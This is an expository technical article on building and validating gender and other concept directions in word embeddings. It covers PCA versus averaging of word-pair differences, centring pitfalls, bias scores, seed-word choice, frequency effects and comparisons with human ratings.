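If the words in each pair differed only in gender, all ten difference vectors would be the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example in which "grandmother" is *wise* plus *gal* and "grandfather" is *wise* plus *guy*, so subtracting "grandfather" from "grandmother" leaves *gal* minus *guy*. They give three reasons why the real difference vectors aren't parallel.

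Each pair has biases of its own. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is wider than for other gender pairs. Words also have several senses, and often only one member of a pair has the extra sense. "Grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother" isn't used that way. Finally, every vector is learned from a finite amount of text, so it contains chance error.

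Combining pairs helps with some of this. Chance errors in different pairs are mostly unrelated, so averaging ten differences of similar length cuts the squared length of the error to about a tenth. Averaging also dilutes the effect of an odd sense of one word. But it doesn't remove a bias that all the pairs share, however many there are. If newspapers mention families more often around each of the ten female words than around its male counterpart, the combined direction will point partly towards families.

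### From ten differences to one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the computation in two ways. In their discussion of the gender direction, they write that they computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors. Step 1 of their formal algorithm instead subtracts each pair's mean from both of its words and finds the direction along which the resulting 20 vectors vary most. In a code comment, the programmers of Responsibly, a software library that reimplements the method, call the first description a mistake because the original program follows the second.

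The two descriptions can be reconciled. Let *x* and *y* be the words of a pair and *d* their difference, x − y. Their mean is (x + y)/2, so subtracting it leaves d/2 for *x* and −d/2 for *y*. Step 1 looks for the direction *u*, of length 1, that gives the largest value of

Σ [ (u·d/2)² + (−u·d/2)² ] / 2 = ¼ Σ (u·d)²

where the sum runs over the pairs. The factor of ¼ is the same for every direction, so it can't affect which one wins. Step 1 therefore finds the direction on which the ten differences have the largest total squared projection. In matrix notation it uses C = ¼ Σ d dᵀ, which is proportional to the uncentred second moment of the differences. "Uncentred" means that the computation does not subtract the average difference first.

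*Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) proves that Step 1 is a principal component analysis of the 20 half-differences, whose mean is zero because they come in opposite pairs. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) gets the same direction by listing every difference twice, once as x − y and once as y − x. The WEFE library subtracts each pair's mean, as Responsibly does.

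Subtracting each pair's mean removes differences between pairs before the search for a direction begins. The simplest of the four ways to find a direction in *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) skips this step and runs principal component analysis on the words themselves, such as man, woman, brother, sister, he and she. But about 80% of the squared length of "she" is common to "she" and "he". In a list that mixes pronouns with relatives, the greatest variation may well be between those two groups, and the first component would then separate "he" and "she" from "brother" and "sister".

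An invented example shows what Step 1 produces when the differences agree only partly. Suppose all ten differences have length 1 and each has a cosine of 0.5 with every other. Each difference has a dot product of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 with their sum, *s*, so the squared length of *s* is 10 × 5.5 = 55. The projection of each difference on the direction of *s* is 5.5/√55, or about 0.74, and its square is 0.55. The ten squared projections add up to 5.5, and the squared lengths of the differences total 10, so the first component accounts for 55%. The other 4.5 is spread evenly over nine directions at right angles to *s*, each with 5% of the total.

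The real figures seem to be similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one direction explained most of the variance in their ten differences. They compared this with ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, whose shares fall gradually from about 13% for the first component to about 7% for the last. *Visualizing the Debiasing of a Word Embedding*, a student replication by York, Ellis and colleagues at Carleton College, found that the first two components together explained 70%. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) reports about 48% for the first component and nearly 80% for the first five.

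These percentages are hard to compare across different numbers of pairs. For *n* differences of length 1, with the same positive cosine *c* between every two of them, the first component's share is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With *c* at 0.5, that is 75% for two pairs, 55% for ten and 51% for forty, although the differences are equally aligned in all three cases. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component explains less than 50%. That threshold is reasonable for ten pairs, but two pairs would meet it even if their differences were at right angles.

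Step 1 also gives more weight to longer differences, because it doesn't scale them to the same length. Bolukbasi and colleagues did scale each difference to length 1 for their plot of the percentages. Given the cosines above, she minus he has a squared length of 0.78 and woman minus man has 0.46, so she minus he has 1.7 times as much weight in Step 1.

### Subtracting the wrong mean

The phrase "principal components of the differences" can lead to a serious error. Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of its input vectors, and standard software does this automatically. The mean of the ten raw differences is the gender direction itself, or at least the best estimate of it, so subtracting it removes what the analysis is meant to find.

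In the example, every difference has a projection of 0.74 on the direction of *s*, so the average difference points in that direction and has a length of 0.74. Subtracting the average leaves all ten differences with a projection of zero on *s*. The remainders have a total squared length of 4.5, spread equally over nine directions, so each direction accounts for 11%. The software will still return a "first component", but it will be an arbitrary direction at right angles to the one the ten pairs share.

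Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, gives the general formula:

centred covariance = uncentred second moment − μμᵀ

where μ is the mean vector. When the largest uncentred component lies along μ, as it does here, the last term removes it. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the result for this case: each remaining component moves up one place, so the old second component becomes the new first.

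Whether the error does damage depends on the order of the words within each pair, which should not matter. Suppose five of the ten differences run from male to female and five from female to male. The gender parts cancel in the average, leaving a short vector at right angles to the gender direction. Subtracting it does little harm, and the first component is again the gender direction, with 5.5/9.5, or 58%, of the variance. The same program can miss gender completely when every pair is in the same order.

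| Input to the analysis | Mean subtracted | First component |
|---|---|---|
| the 20 words | each pair's own mean | gender direction, 55% |
| ten differences, female minus male | none | gender direction, 55% |
| ten differences, female minus male | average difference | arbitrary direction at right angles to gender, 11% |
| ten differences, five of them reversed | average difference | gender direction, 58% |

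Although a low first percentage suggests a problem, the first component can account for a high percentage and still miss the direction the differences share. Suppose three differences in two dimensions are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), which share the horizontal direction. Without centring, the first component is horizontal and accounts for 27/29, or 93%, of the total. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so the first component is vertical and accounts for 100%, a higher percentage for the wrong direction.

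Centring the difference vectors can destroy the result, but the literature doesn't always make this clear. Rathore and colleagues write only that there is no need to centre them. Kresin and colleagues assume that the differences have a mean of zero across pairs. But they take every difference in the same order, male minus female, so the mean could be zero only if the pairs had no gender direction in common. The formula they print doesn't subtract a mean, so it would still find the right direction, though a reader might take the assumption as an instruction to subtract the mean first.

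An easy way to check the finished direction is to project the pairs' differences onto it, with every difference taken in the same order. If the direction represents what the pairs share, nearly all the projections should have the same sign. In both examples above, the centring error produces a direction at right angles to the average difference, so the projections are a mix of positive and negative values that add up to zero.

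### Taking the average instead

A researcher can avoid the problem by using the average difference as the direction. In the example with equal cosines, the average is identical to the first component and has a cosine of 0.74 with each of the ten differences. The only requirement is that every pair be in the same order.

The average difference across the pairs equals the difference between the average of the female words and the average of the male words. Rathore and colleagues call this the two-means method, and it needs neither pairs nor groups of equal size. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) uses it to build a gender direction from first names, which are not opposites the way "man" and "woman" are. Matching "she" with "father" and "mother" with "he" would leave the average difference unchanged, whereas the first component depends on how the words are paired.

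The first component is a kind of average too, but a weighted one. It satisfies

λu = Σ (u·d) d

where λ is the total squared projection. Each difference counts in proportion to its own projection on the result, so a pair that agrees with the emerging direction gains influence and a pair at right angles to it has none. This is useful when one bad pair disagrees with nine good ones. When most of the pairs agree only weakly, however, a few unusual pairs can take over.

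Averaging the differences and taking their first principal component can even give directions at right angles. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two pairs, whose differences in one version are (2, −4) and (2, 4). Their average is (2, 0), which is horizontal, but their squared vertical projections add up to 32 and their squared horizontal ones to only 8, so the first component is vertical. If the bias score uses that component, a word at (0, 1) gets the highest possible score even though it is equally close to both groups, while a word at (1, 0) gets zero. This requires two differences that point partly against each other, here with a cosine of −0.6. If all the differences have the same length and the same positive cosine with one another, the two methods always agree. Ordinary gender pairs in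 word embeddings are probably close enough to that for the choice of method to matter little.

It mattered more when Schröder and colleagues took vectors for 25 gender pairs from BERT, an early language model. The pairs' directions correlated very weakly with one another, and the first component mostly reflected two pairs that differed a lot from the rest. When computed without those two, it represented the other 23 better.

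Two pairs can determine the first principal component even when the other 23 share a different direction. As a hypothetical example, suppose all the differences have length 1, the 23 have a cosine of 0.04 with one another, and the other two have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and are at right angles to the rest. The total squared projection is 1 + 22 × 0.04 = 1.88 along the direction shared by the 23 and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 along the direction shared by the two, so the latter becomes the first component. In the plain average, by contrast, the 23 account for 92% of the squared length.

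Schröder and colleagues recommend checking the correlations between the pairs' directions before trusting the first component. If they are weak, a single direction may not be enough. Comparing the average with the first component is also useful, because a large angle between them means that the pairs' directions are inconsistent in some way. For a consistent list of pairs, the average seems the better default, because it is simpler and has no centring step that could go wrong.

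### What the direction showed

Most of the best-known results come from the single pair she–he, not all ten pairs together. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto she minus he, leaving out words such as "businesswoman" whose spelling suggests a gender. The most extreme occupations were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite on the "she" side, and maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain on the "he" side.

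Ten crowd workers also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their judgements and the projections was 0.51. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this strong, though it means that one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. They repeated the projection with a second embedding, trained with a different algorithm (GloVe) on web pages instead of news, and the two sets of projections had a rank correlation of 0.81. So the ranking isn't specific to one algorithm or one collection of text. It could still reflect something other than gender, if "she" and "he" differ in that respect in both kinds of text.

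The first component of the ten pairs, *g*, comes in when Bolukbasi and colleagues define a score for the whole embedding, called direct bias:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here *N* is a set of words that should be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 0, any overlap with the gender direction, however small, counts fully. At *c* = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine. For 327 occupations and *c* = 1, the score was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Responsibly's version gives 0.073.

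Whether 0.08 is large depends on the value expected by chance. The average absolute cosine between random directions in *D* dimensions is about √(2/(πD)), which is 0.046 for 300 dimensions. The occupations' average is 1.7 times that, a real but modest effect. In 100 dimensions, random directions would also average 0.08.

Mirzaev and colleagues found this dependence when they trained skip-gram vectors of various sizes on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. Direct bias fell towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. The cosines between random words did too, which suggests that the decline comes from the geometry and not from larger embeddings being fairer. In some cases, changing the number of dimensions changed which of two text collections looked more biased. The ranking of professions was much more stable, at least with 128 dimensions or more. A direct bias of 0.08 is therefore hard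 to interpret without the number of dimensions, while an ordering of words along the direction is more likely to carry over from one embedding to another.

### Why zero is not a neutral point

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "female" and "male" both have positive projections on *g*, although that of "female" is larger. If we read a positive projection as female, a negative one as male and zero as neutral, "male" would therefore be a female word.

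They say they can only speculate about the cause, and suggest phrases such as "male nurse" and "she was assaulted by the male". The "male nurse" explanation is plausible. People tend to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected, and Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". The word "male" thus often appears alongside words typical of women. The same habit might explain why female–male did so badly on the crowd's stereotyped words.

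This can happen because the direction is computed only from differences within pairs. For vectors of length 1, the midpoint of "she" and "he" projects to exactly zero on she minus he. But *g* combines ten pairs, and Step 1 subtracts each pair's midpoint before finding the direction, so nothing in the computation makes those midpoints project to zero on *g*. In an invented example, "female" projects to 0.30, "male" to 0.10, "she" to 0.25 and "he" to −0.25. A word at 0.15 is then on the female side of the midpoint between "she" and "he", which is 0, but on the male side of the midpoint between "female" and "male", which is 0.20.

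Stereotyped words can be lopsided in a similar way. The university course page *word bias* gives these scores on a she–he axis, where positive means closer to "she":

| Stereotypically female | Score | Stereotypically male | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sewing | 0.302 | carpentry | −0.028 |
| nurse | 0.333 | surgeon | −0.048 |
| softball | 0.260 | baseball | −0.066 |
| cosmetics | 0.331 | pharmaceuticals | −0.011 |
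| vocalist | 0.140 | guitarist | −0.041 |

The female words average 0.27 and the male words −0.04. Male words such as "surgeon" and "carpentry" may be almost neutral in the text, with only the female words having a strong association. Or the neutral point may be around 0.1, so that both groups lean by similar amounts in opposite directions. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

Comparisons between words don't depend on where zero is. "Nurse" is further towards the female end than "surgeon" wherever one puts the neutral point, and the occupation rankings stay the same too. Direct bias does depend on the neutral point, because it uses the absolute value of each projection. If all 327 occupations had a projection of +0.08, the score would be 0.08, even though no occupation would be more female than any other. The score would be the same if half were at +0.08 and half at −0.08.

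## Choosing the word pairs and checking that the result is stable

Where a word falls along a direction also depends on the word pairs used to define that direction. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson found that "surgeon" counts as male on one common measure if the direction comes from she–he, but as female if it comes from woman–man. According to *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024), researchers usually choose a few pairs of antonyms and average them. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of seed words (the words that define a pole) from the 18 papers in their survey, and found that researchers didn't always explain their choices and rarely tested them.

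### What a pair brings in besides the concept

An unwanted property affects the difference only if one word has more of it than the other. "Gal" and "guy" are both casual, so their casualness cancels. But "guy" is an everyday word and "gal" is rather dated, so their difference probably includes datedness as well as gender. If one word has an extra sense, as "man" does as a verb, that sense also stays in the difference.

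Names are riskier, because they also reflect the age and ethnicity of the people who have them. Antoniak and Mimno cite work by João Sedoc and Lyle Ungar in which names and pronouns gave different directions, and a direction meant to represent gender could represent age instead. Surnames can fail to give a useful direction at all. A published list of Black American surnames and one of white American surnames both include Harris and Robinson, and the direction between the two lists barely separates the lists.

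Seed words can also contain the stereotype the researcher wants to measure. Antoniak and Mimno found a published list for domestic work that includes "mom" and "mum". A study that used this list to test whether a text associates women with housework would find that it does, partly because the list contains words for women. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which could make older people look ugly by definition.

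Other contamination comes from the training text, and reading the pairs would not reveal it. Antoniak and Mimno trained vectors on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016 and built a gender direction from the usual ten pairs. The words at the female end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant", and those at the male end were "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets, so the direction evidently reflected coverage of the baseball season as well as gender.

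### How word frequency enters the difference

Embeddings also encode how common a word is. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, build on earlier findings that the squared length of a word's vector depends linearly on the logarithm of its frequency. This distorts scores that subtract one cosine from another. Suppose "door" is neutral, with a dot product of 2 with both "male" and "female", but the vector for "male" has length 4 and the vector for "female" has length 5. Dividing by these lengths gives 0.5 and 0.4, so "door" appears male.

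Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, if the vectors reproduce the word counts exactly, a neutral word scores zero on such a measure only when the two poles are equally frequent. They recommend keeping the vectors' original lengths, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not do.

Frequency can also affect the difference vector itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, point to evidence that common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding. In a simplified model where frequency has a direction of its own, **f**, the difference between two words *x* and *y* is

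**x** − **y** = concept + [log p(x) − log p(y)] **f**

where p is a word's frequency. The second term disappears if the two words are equally common. It also averages out if the first word is rarer in some pairs and the second in others. But if the rarer word is always at the same pole, adding pairs doesn't help. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that man–woman and boy–girl have roughly equal frequencies in most texts, while pleasant–unpleasant may not. A list of opposites made with "un-" is likely to have this problem throughout.

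Wang and colleagues tested the effect by changing the frequency of one word. They duplicated the sentences containing "boy" in a billion-word training text, retrained the embedding and compared the ten gender differences before and after. The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its cosines with the other nine differences changed more than the cosines among those nine. Doubling the sentences with "daughter" had a similar effect. So the effect exists but seems modest, since doubling a word's frequency is a large change and even the untouched man–woman pair moved a little.

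As a remedy, they remove one of the main components of the whole vocabulary before computing the gender direction. They test each component and choose the one whose removal most reduces a measure of gender bias. This was the second component in one embedding and the eighth in another. Because the procedure selects whatever lowers the bias score, its success doesn't show that the component represents frequency. Matching the frequencies when choosing the pairs is simpler.

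### How often a change of pair changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues used the Google News vectors, the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and 320 professions. They scored every profession on each pair separately. The standard measure is a profession's cosine with the female word minus its cosine with the male word, so a positive score means female. They then used each pair to label every profession female or male, and computed Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between the ten sets of labels. Kappa is 1 if the labels always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

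The kappa was 0.45 for the standard measure and 0.42 for the relational inner product association (RIPA), a measure by Ethayarajh and colleagues that keeps the word vectors at their original length and projects them onto the difference between the pair's vectors. It was 0.29 for a third measure, which counts female-leaning and male-leaning words among a profession's 100 nearest neighbours. About a quarter of the professions kept the same label on all ten pairs with each of the first two measures, and fewer than 15% did with the third. The change for "surgeon" was measured with RIPA. For any one pair, RIPA and the standard measure mostly agreed (an average kappa of 0.83), so the choice of pair mattered more than the choice between those two formulas.

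Capital letters had a surprisingly large effect. Zhang and colleagues compared the labels from each pair with those from its capitalised form, such as She–He. On the standard measure, agreement averaged 0.42, with 0.65 for she–he, 0.28 for daughter–son and 0.03 for gal–guy. The gal–guy score is presumably so low because "Gal" and "Guy" are often first names. Changing the form of the profession word had similar effects. With she–he, for example, "surgeon" is labelled male and "surgeons" female.

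Zhang and colleagues also tried 26 animal words with a definite sex, such as "hen" and "rooster". With the she–he pair, the standard measure matched the true sex for 20 of the 26 words (kappa 0.54). With female–male, it matched for 14 (kappa 0.08), barely better than guessing. Female–male also did worst on the crowd's stereotyped words in the earlier test, so the pair that names a concept may be a poor choice for measuring it.

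The angles between the pairs make most of this disagreement unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 among the ten differences. Two directions with that cosine are 60° apart, so a word vector pointing in a random direction has a 60/180, or one in three, chance of having projections of opposite sign on the two. The two pairs would agree on two thirds of such words. If half the labels are female, chance agreement is one half, and kappa is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or 0.33.

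The same reasoning works for all ten pairs at once. Ten scores with a correlation of 0.5 behave like z₁ − z₀, z₂ − z₀, …, z₁₀ − z₀, where the eleven *z* values are independent random numbers. All ten scores are positive if z₀ is the smallest of the eleven and negative if it is the largest, each with a probability of 1/11. So 18% of random words would get the same label from every pair. Agreement on the professions was only slightly higher than for random words, with a kappa of 0.45 and about 25% of professions getting the same label from every pair.

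The size of the scores is harder to explain this way. On the standard measure, changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of ordinary words' scores 69% of the time. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 would differ by that much only 32% of the time. The professions' scores may be more spread out than those of ordinary words, or the pairs may have different neutral points, as female–male and she–he seem to.

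Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that replacing man–woman with king–queen would have a negligible effect on RIPA. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the RIPA scores of 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed sign. The original claim applies to pairs with roughly the same difference vector. The result shows that even this textbook example doesn't meet that condition, but it doesn't refute the mathematics. Ethayarajh and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of pair reverses a result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the poles are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman".

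Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is reliable enough to capture social bias. Their experiments support this for single pairs, but they didn't test the average of all ten. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, looked at 23 gender pairs together and found them mostly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7 in most cases. Cronbach's alpha estimates how reliable the average of several measurements is. For *n* pairs whose scores vary equally and have an average correlation *r*, it is

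α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only 0.09, so a list can pass this lenient threshold even if its pairs have little in common. With an average correlation of 0.5, even ten pairs would have an alpha of 0.91, and their average can be quite stable even though any two of them often disagree.

Du and colleagues also trained each embedding 32 times with different random starting values. Most words and pairs kept similar scores across the runs. Scores were more consistent for singular pairs such as boy–girl than for plural ones such as boys–girls, and for common words than for rare ones. For common words, the choice of pair therefore seems to cause more instability than randomness in training.

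### Shuffling the partners

To test whether it matters which words are paired, Antoniak and Mimno kept the twenty gender words but shuffled the partners, so that "herself" might be paired with "man". The first principal component dominated with the original pairs, but no component did after shuffling, and the words at the two ends of the first component were less clearly female and male. But when they shuffled eight pairs for social class, such as richest–poorest, the first component explained more variance than before. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

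Shuffling the pairs changes the individual differences but not their average. *Herself* minus *man* includes both gender and the contrast between a pronoun and a noun, so gender accounts for a smaller share of the difference. The social-class result may have a similar cause. A shuffled pair such as luxury–poorest contrasts a noun with a superlative as well as wealth with poverty. A few such contrasts could produce a first component that explains much of the variance but has little to do with class, so a larger share of variance doesn't necessarily mean a better direction.

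van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study with their own code because the original code wasn't public. They confirmed most of its results, including the loss of the dominant gender component, and again found cases where shuffling raised the explained variance. On their shuffled gender direction, "mother" and "boyfriend" fell at the same end. One of the shuffled lists they print still contains two of the ten original pairs, "mother" with "father" and "female" with "male". A proper test should exclude the original pairs and use many shuffles.

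Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, designed such a test. They took 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each and compared the cosines among the true differences with those among differences from 50 random shuffles. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine from the true set is higher than one from a shuffled set, so 0.5 means that the matching makes no difference. The results for the Google News vectors were:

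| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as singular–plural | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.68 |
| Factual, such as country–capital | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms and antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.54 |

For the factual relations, shuffling the pairs hardly lowers the cosine. France minus Beijing is nearly as parallel to the other differences as France minus Paris, because countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another. Parallel differences may therefore show only that the two poles form separate groups of words. The very low figure for word meaning fits the earlier finding that opposites in general share no common direction.

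Separate groups of words may be enough for a concept direction. To tell warm words from cold ones, a researcher doesn't need the direction to lead from "hot" to "cold" rather than to "chilly". But the two groups can also differ in many other ways, and matching the words well removes some of those differences.

### Similar poles

Antoniak and Mimno also found that directions explain less variance when the two lists of seed words are similar. They generated each list by picking a random word and its four nearest neighbours. For pairs of noun lists from Wikipedia, the correlation between the similarity of the lists and the variance explained by the first component was −0.67. One likely reason is that chance error makes up a larger share of the difference between two vectors when that difference is short. In the replication, the same tendency appeared in Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but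 was almost absent or slightly reversed in two collections of book reviews.

Similar poles are still the better choice, and using more pairs can offset the extra noise. Dissimilar poles can produce a strong direction that represents no useful concept. For example, one of the most clearly separated pairs of generated lists set "mile", "miles", "yards", "yard" and "feet" against "example", "instance", "purposes", "explanation" and "shorthand". In the tests by Fournier and colleagues, relations with more similar words within each pair had higher pairing consistency.

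### How many pairs are enough

The number needed depends mainly on how parallel the differences are. Suppose every difference has length 1 and consists of a part that all pairs share and a part of its own, unrelated to the others. If any two differences have a cosine of *c*, the shared part has a squared length of *c* and the other part 1 − *c*. Averaging *n* differences leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the squared length of the rest to (1 − c)/n. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is therefore

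√[ nc / (1 + (n − 1)c) ]

| Cosine between pairs | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | 20 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Five pairs with a cosine of 0.5 give a better estimate than fifty with a cosine of 0.05. For gender in the Google News vectors, where the average cosine is 0.5, going from ten pairs to twenty would add very little. Austin Kozlowski and colleagues, cited by Antoniak and Mimno, also found that using more pairs brought only small improvements. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) needed only a few pairs to derive directions for complexity, formality and figurativeness in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*.

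*Forging Better Axes* (Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston, 2023) compares ways of predicting how accurate a direction will be. The best was PairDir, a measure of how parallel the pairs' differences are, according to the manual page for *test_anchors*, a software function that computes it. This result supports choosing pairs whose differences are close to parallel before adding more pairs.

### The checks, in order

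A researcher can run all these checks on a finished list of pairs, with every difference taken in the same order and scaled to length 1. The expected values apply to ten pairs with an average cosine of 0.5, as for gender in the Google News vectors. Other concepts may have lower values and need more pairs.

| Check | Good result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two words' frequencies in each pair | Similar, or unequal in both directions | The direction partly measures frequency |
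| Compute the cosine between every two differences | About 0.5 on average | If all are low, the pairs share no single direction; if one pair's are low, that pair is the problem |
| Leave out each pair in turn and compare it with the average of the rest | A cosine of about 0.67 | Near zero, the pair adds mostly noise; below zero, it may be in the wrong order |
| Shuffle the partners many times | Lower cosines than for the true pairs | If there is no drop, the poles differ only as groups |
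| Replace the pairs with random ones | Cosines near zero | If random pairs do as well, the agreement has nothing to do with the concept |
| Build a direction from a second list with no words in common | A cosine of about 0.9 with the first | The two lists measure partly different things |

Leaving the pair out matters because a difference always resembles an average that includes it. By a formula that Fournier and colleagues derive, ten completely unrelated differences would have an average cosine of 0.32 with their own average, and fifty would have 0.14. With the pair left out, the expected value is zero. Repeating the final analysis without each pair in turn is also useful. If the ranking of occupations changes a lot when one pair is missing, it depends on that pair, even if the pair's cosine looks normal.

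A comparison with random pairs is fairer if the random words are of the same kinds as the real ones, such as pronouns and family terms for a gender list. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of four random words and found that the differences had an average cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Almost any list of related pairs looks impressive compared with those results. Fournier and colleagues kept the real words at one pole, drew random words for the other, and still found average cosines between 0.06 and 0.20.

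Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues propose another comparison with unrelated words in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*. They simulate documents in which unrelated words gradually replace the seed words, and measure how steeply the documents' similarity to the direction changes with the share of seed words. Unlike the cosines between pairs, this also works for lists of unpaired words.

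A researcher with a small training text should repeat the checks on several embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno found in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* that including or leaving out particular documents can substantially change the distances between words, especially in small collections. They recommend averaging over embeddings trained on several random resamples of the documents.

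The second list is the strictest check, but only if it represents the same concept. Antoniak and Mimno compared six published lists of female words by their similarity to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results in reviews of romance novels and very different ones in reviews of history and biography. But one of the six consists of stereotyped occupations such as "nanny", "receptionist" and "nurse", and another includes "nun", "witch" and "widow", so some of the disagreement must come from comparing different concepts under one name. Two lists can also agree because they share a bias. A second list of gender words from the same newspaper could lean towards baseball just as the first did. Ruling that out requires evidence from outside the embedding, such as human ratings.

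## Testing the direction against human judgement

People can rate words on the same scale that a direction is meant to represent. To test a small–big direction on animals, a researcher projects "mouse", "dog" and "whale" onto it, asks people how big each animal is, and computes the correlation between the projections and the average ratings. A correlation (*r*) of 1 means that the projections rise in a straight line with the ratings, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

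### The first comparisons

*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) built 732 directions from antonym pairs in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. An and colleagues compared only one direction with human scores, a sentiment direction with ten words at each pole. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.48 for standard English, which means about 74% of the pairs were in the same order, and 0.57 for Twitter. An and colleagues argue that the other directions should work as well because they built them the same way, but later studies found large differences between scales.

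Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, tested directions for gender, class and race. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, such as foods, sports, occupations and first names, from 0 to 100 on each dimension, for example how feminine or masculine a steak is. Across four embeddings, the correlation (*r*) between these ratings and the words' positions along the matching direction ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class, and 0.17 to 0.70 for race.

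Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They used 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or cities by cost, and had 25 people rate the items in each. Each pole consisted of three words, such as "large", "big" and "huge". The median correlation with the human ratings was *r* = 0.47, with a range from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this range, because the average ratings were reliable for most combinations.

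In the same study, Grand and colleagues tested whether the subtraction was necessary. When they projected the words onto one pole alone, the median *r* fell to 0.06, as one would expect if opposites share most of their vectors. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) had also checked whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, produced the good results. When they removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 31 successful combinations, the median *r* fell only from 0.62 to 0.50.

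### Where the agreement breaks down

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "judge", "thug" and "toddler". The questions covered 17 dimensions, including age, gender, race and links to institutions such as medicine. They then tried twelve embeddings with several lists of seed words and several formulas. Across all these conditions, and with three older surveys included, the average correlation between the embedding measures and the survey answers was *r* = 0.32.

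The result depended more on the dimension than on the method. The correlation with human judgement, *r*, was highest for gender and for links to medicine and the family, and lowest for age and most of the racial categories. The choice of seed words made a large difference only for gender, where using the words from the survey's own scale instead of "he" and "she" lowered *r* by about 0.5. Those words were presumably "male" and "female", the pair that also did badly in the earlier tests.

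Joseph and Morgan found that a dimension's accuracy correlated strongly (0.91) with how much the average ratings varied along it. This pattern can arise even if the projections' errors are the same size on every dimension. Suppose the projections equal the true ratings plus errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 32, the correlation between projections and ratings is 32/√(32² + 20²), or 0.85. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 4.7, the correlation is only 0.23.

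The race ratings for first names and for clothing in *The Geometry of Culture* have roughly these two spreads. Its race direction correctly ordered every pair of names with clearly different ratings, but only 52% of such pairs of clothing items. A correlation therefore depends on the word list as well as the direction. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans chose items they expected to differ widely, so their figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary words.

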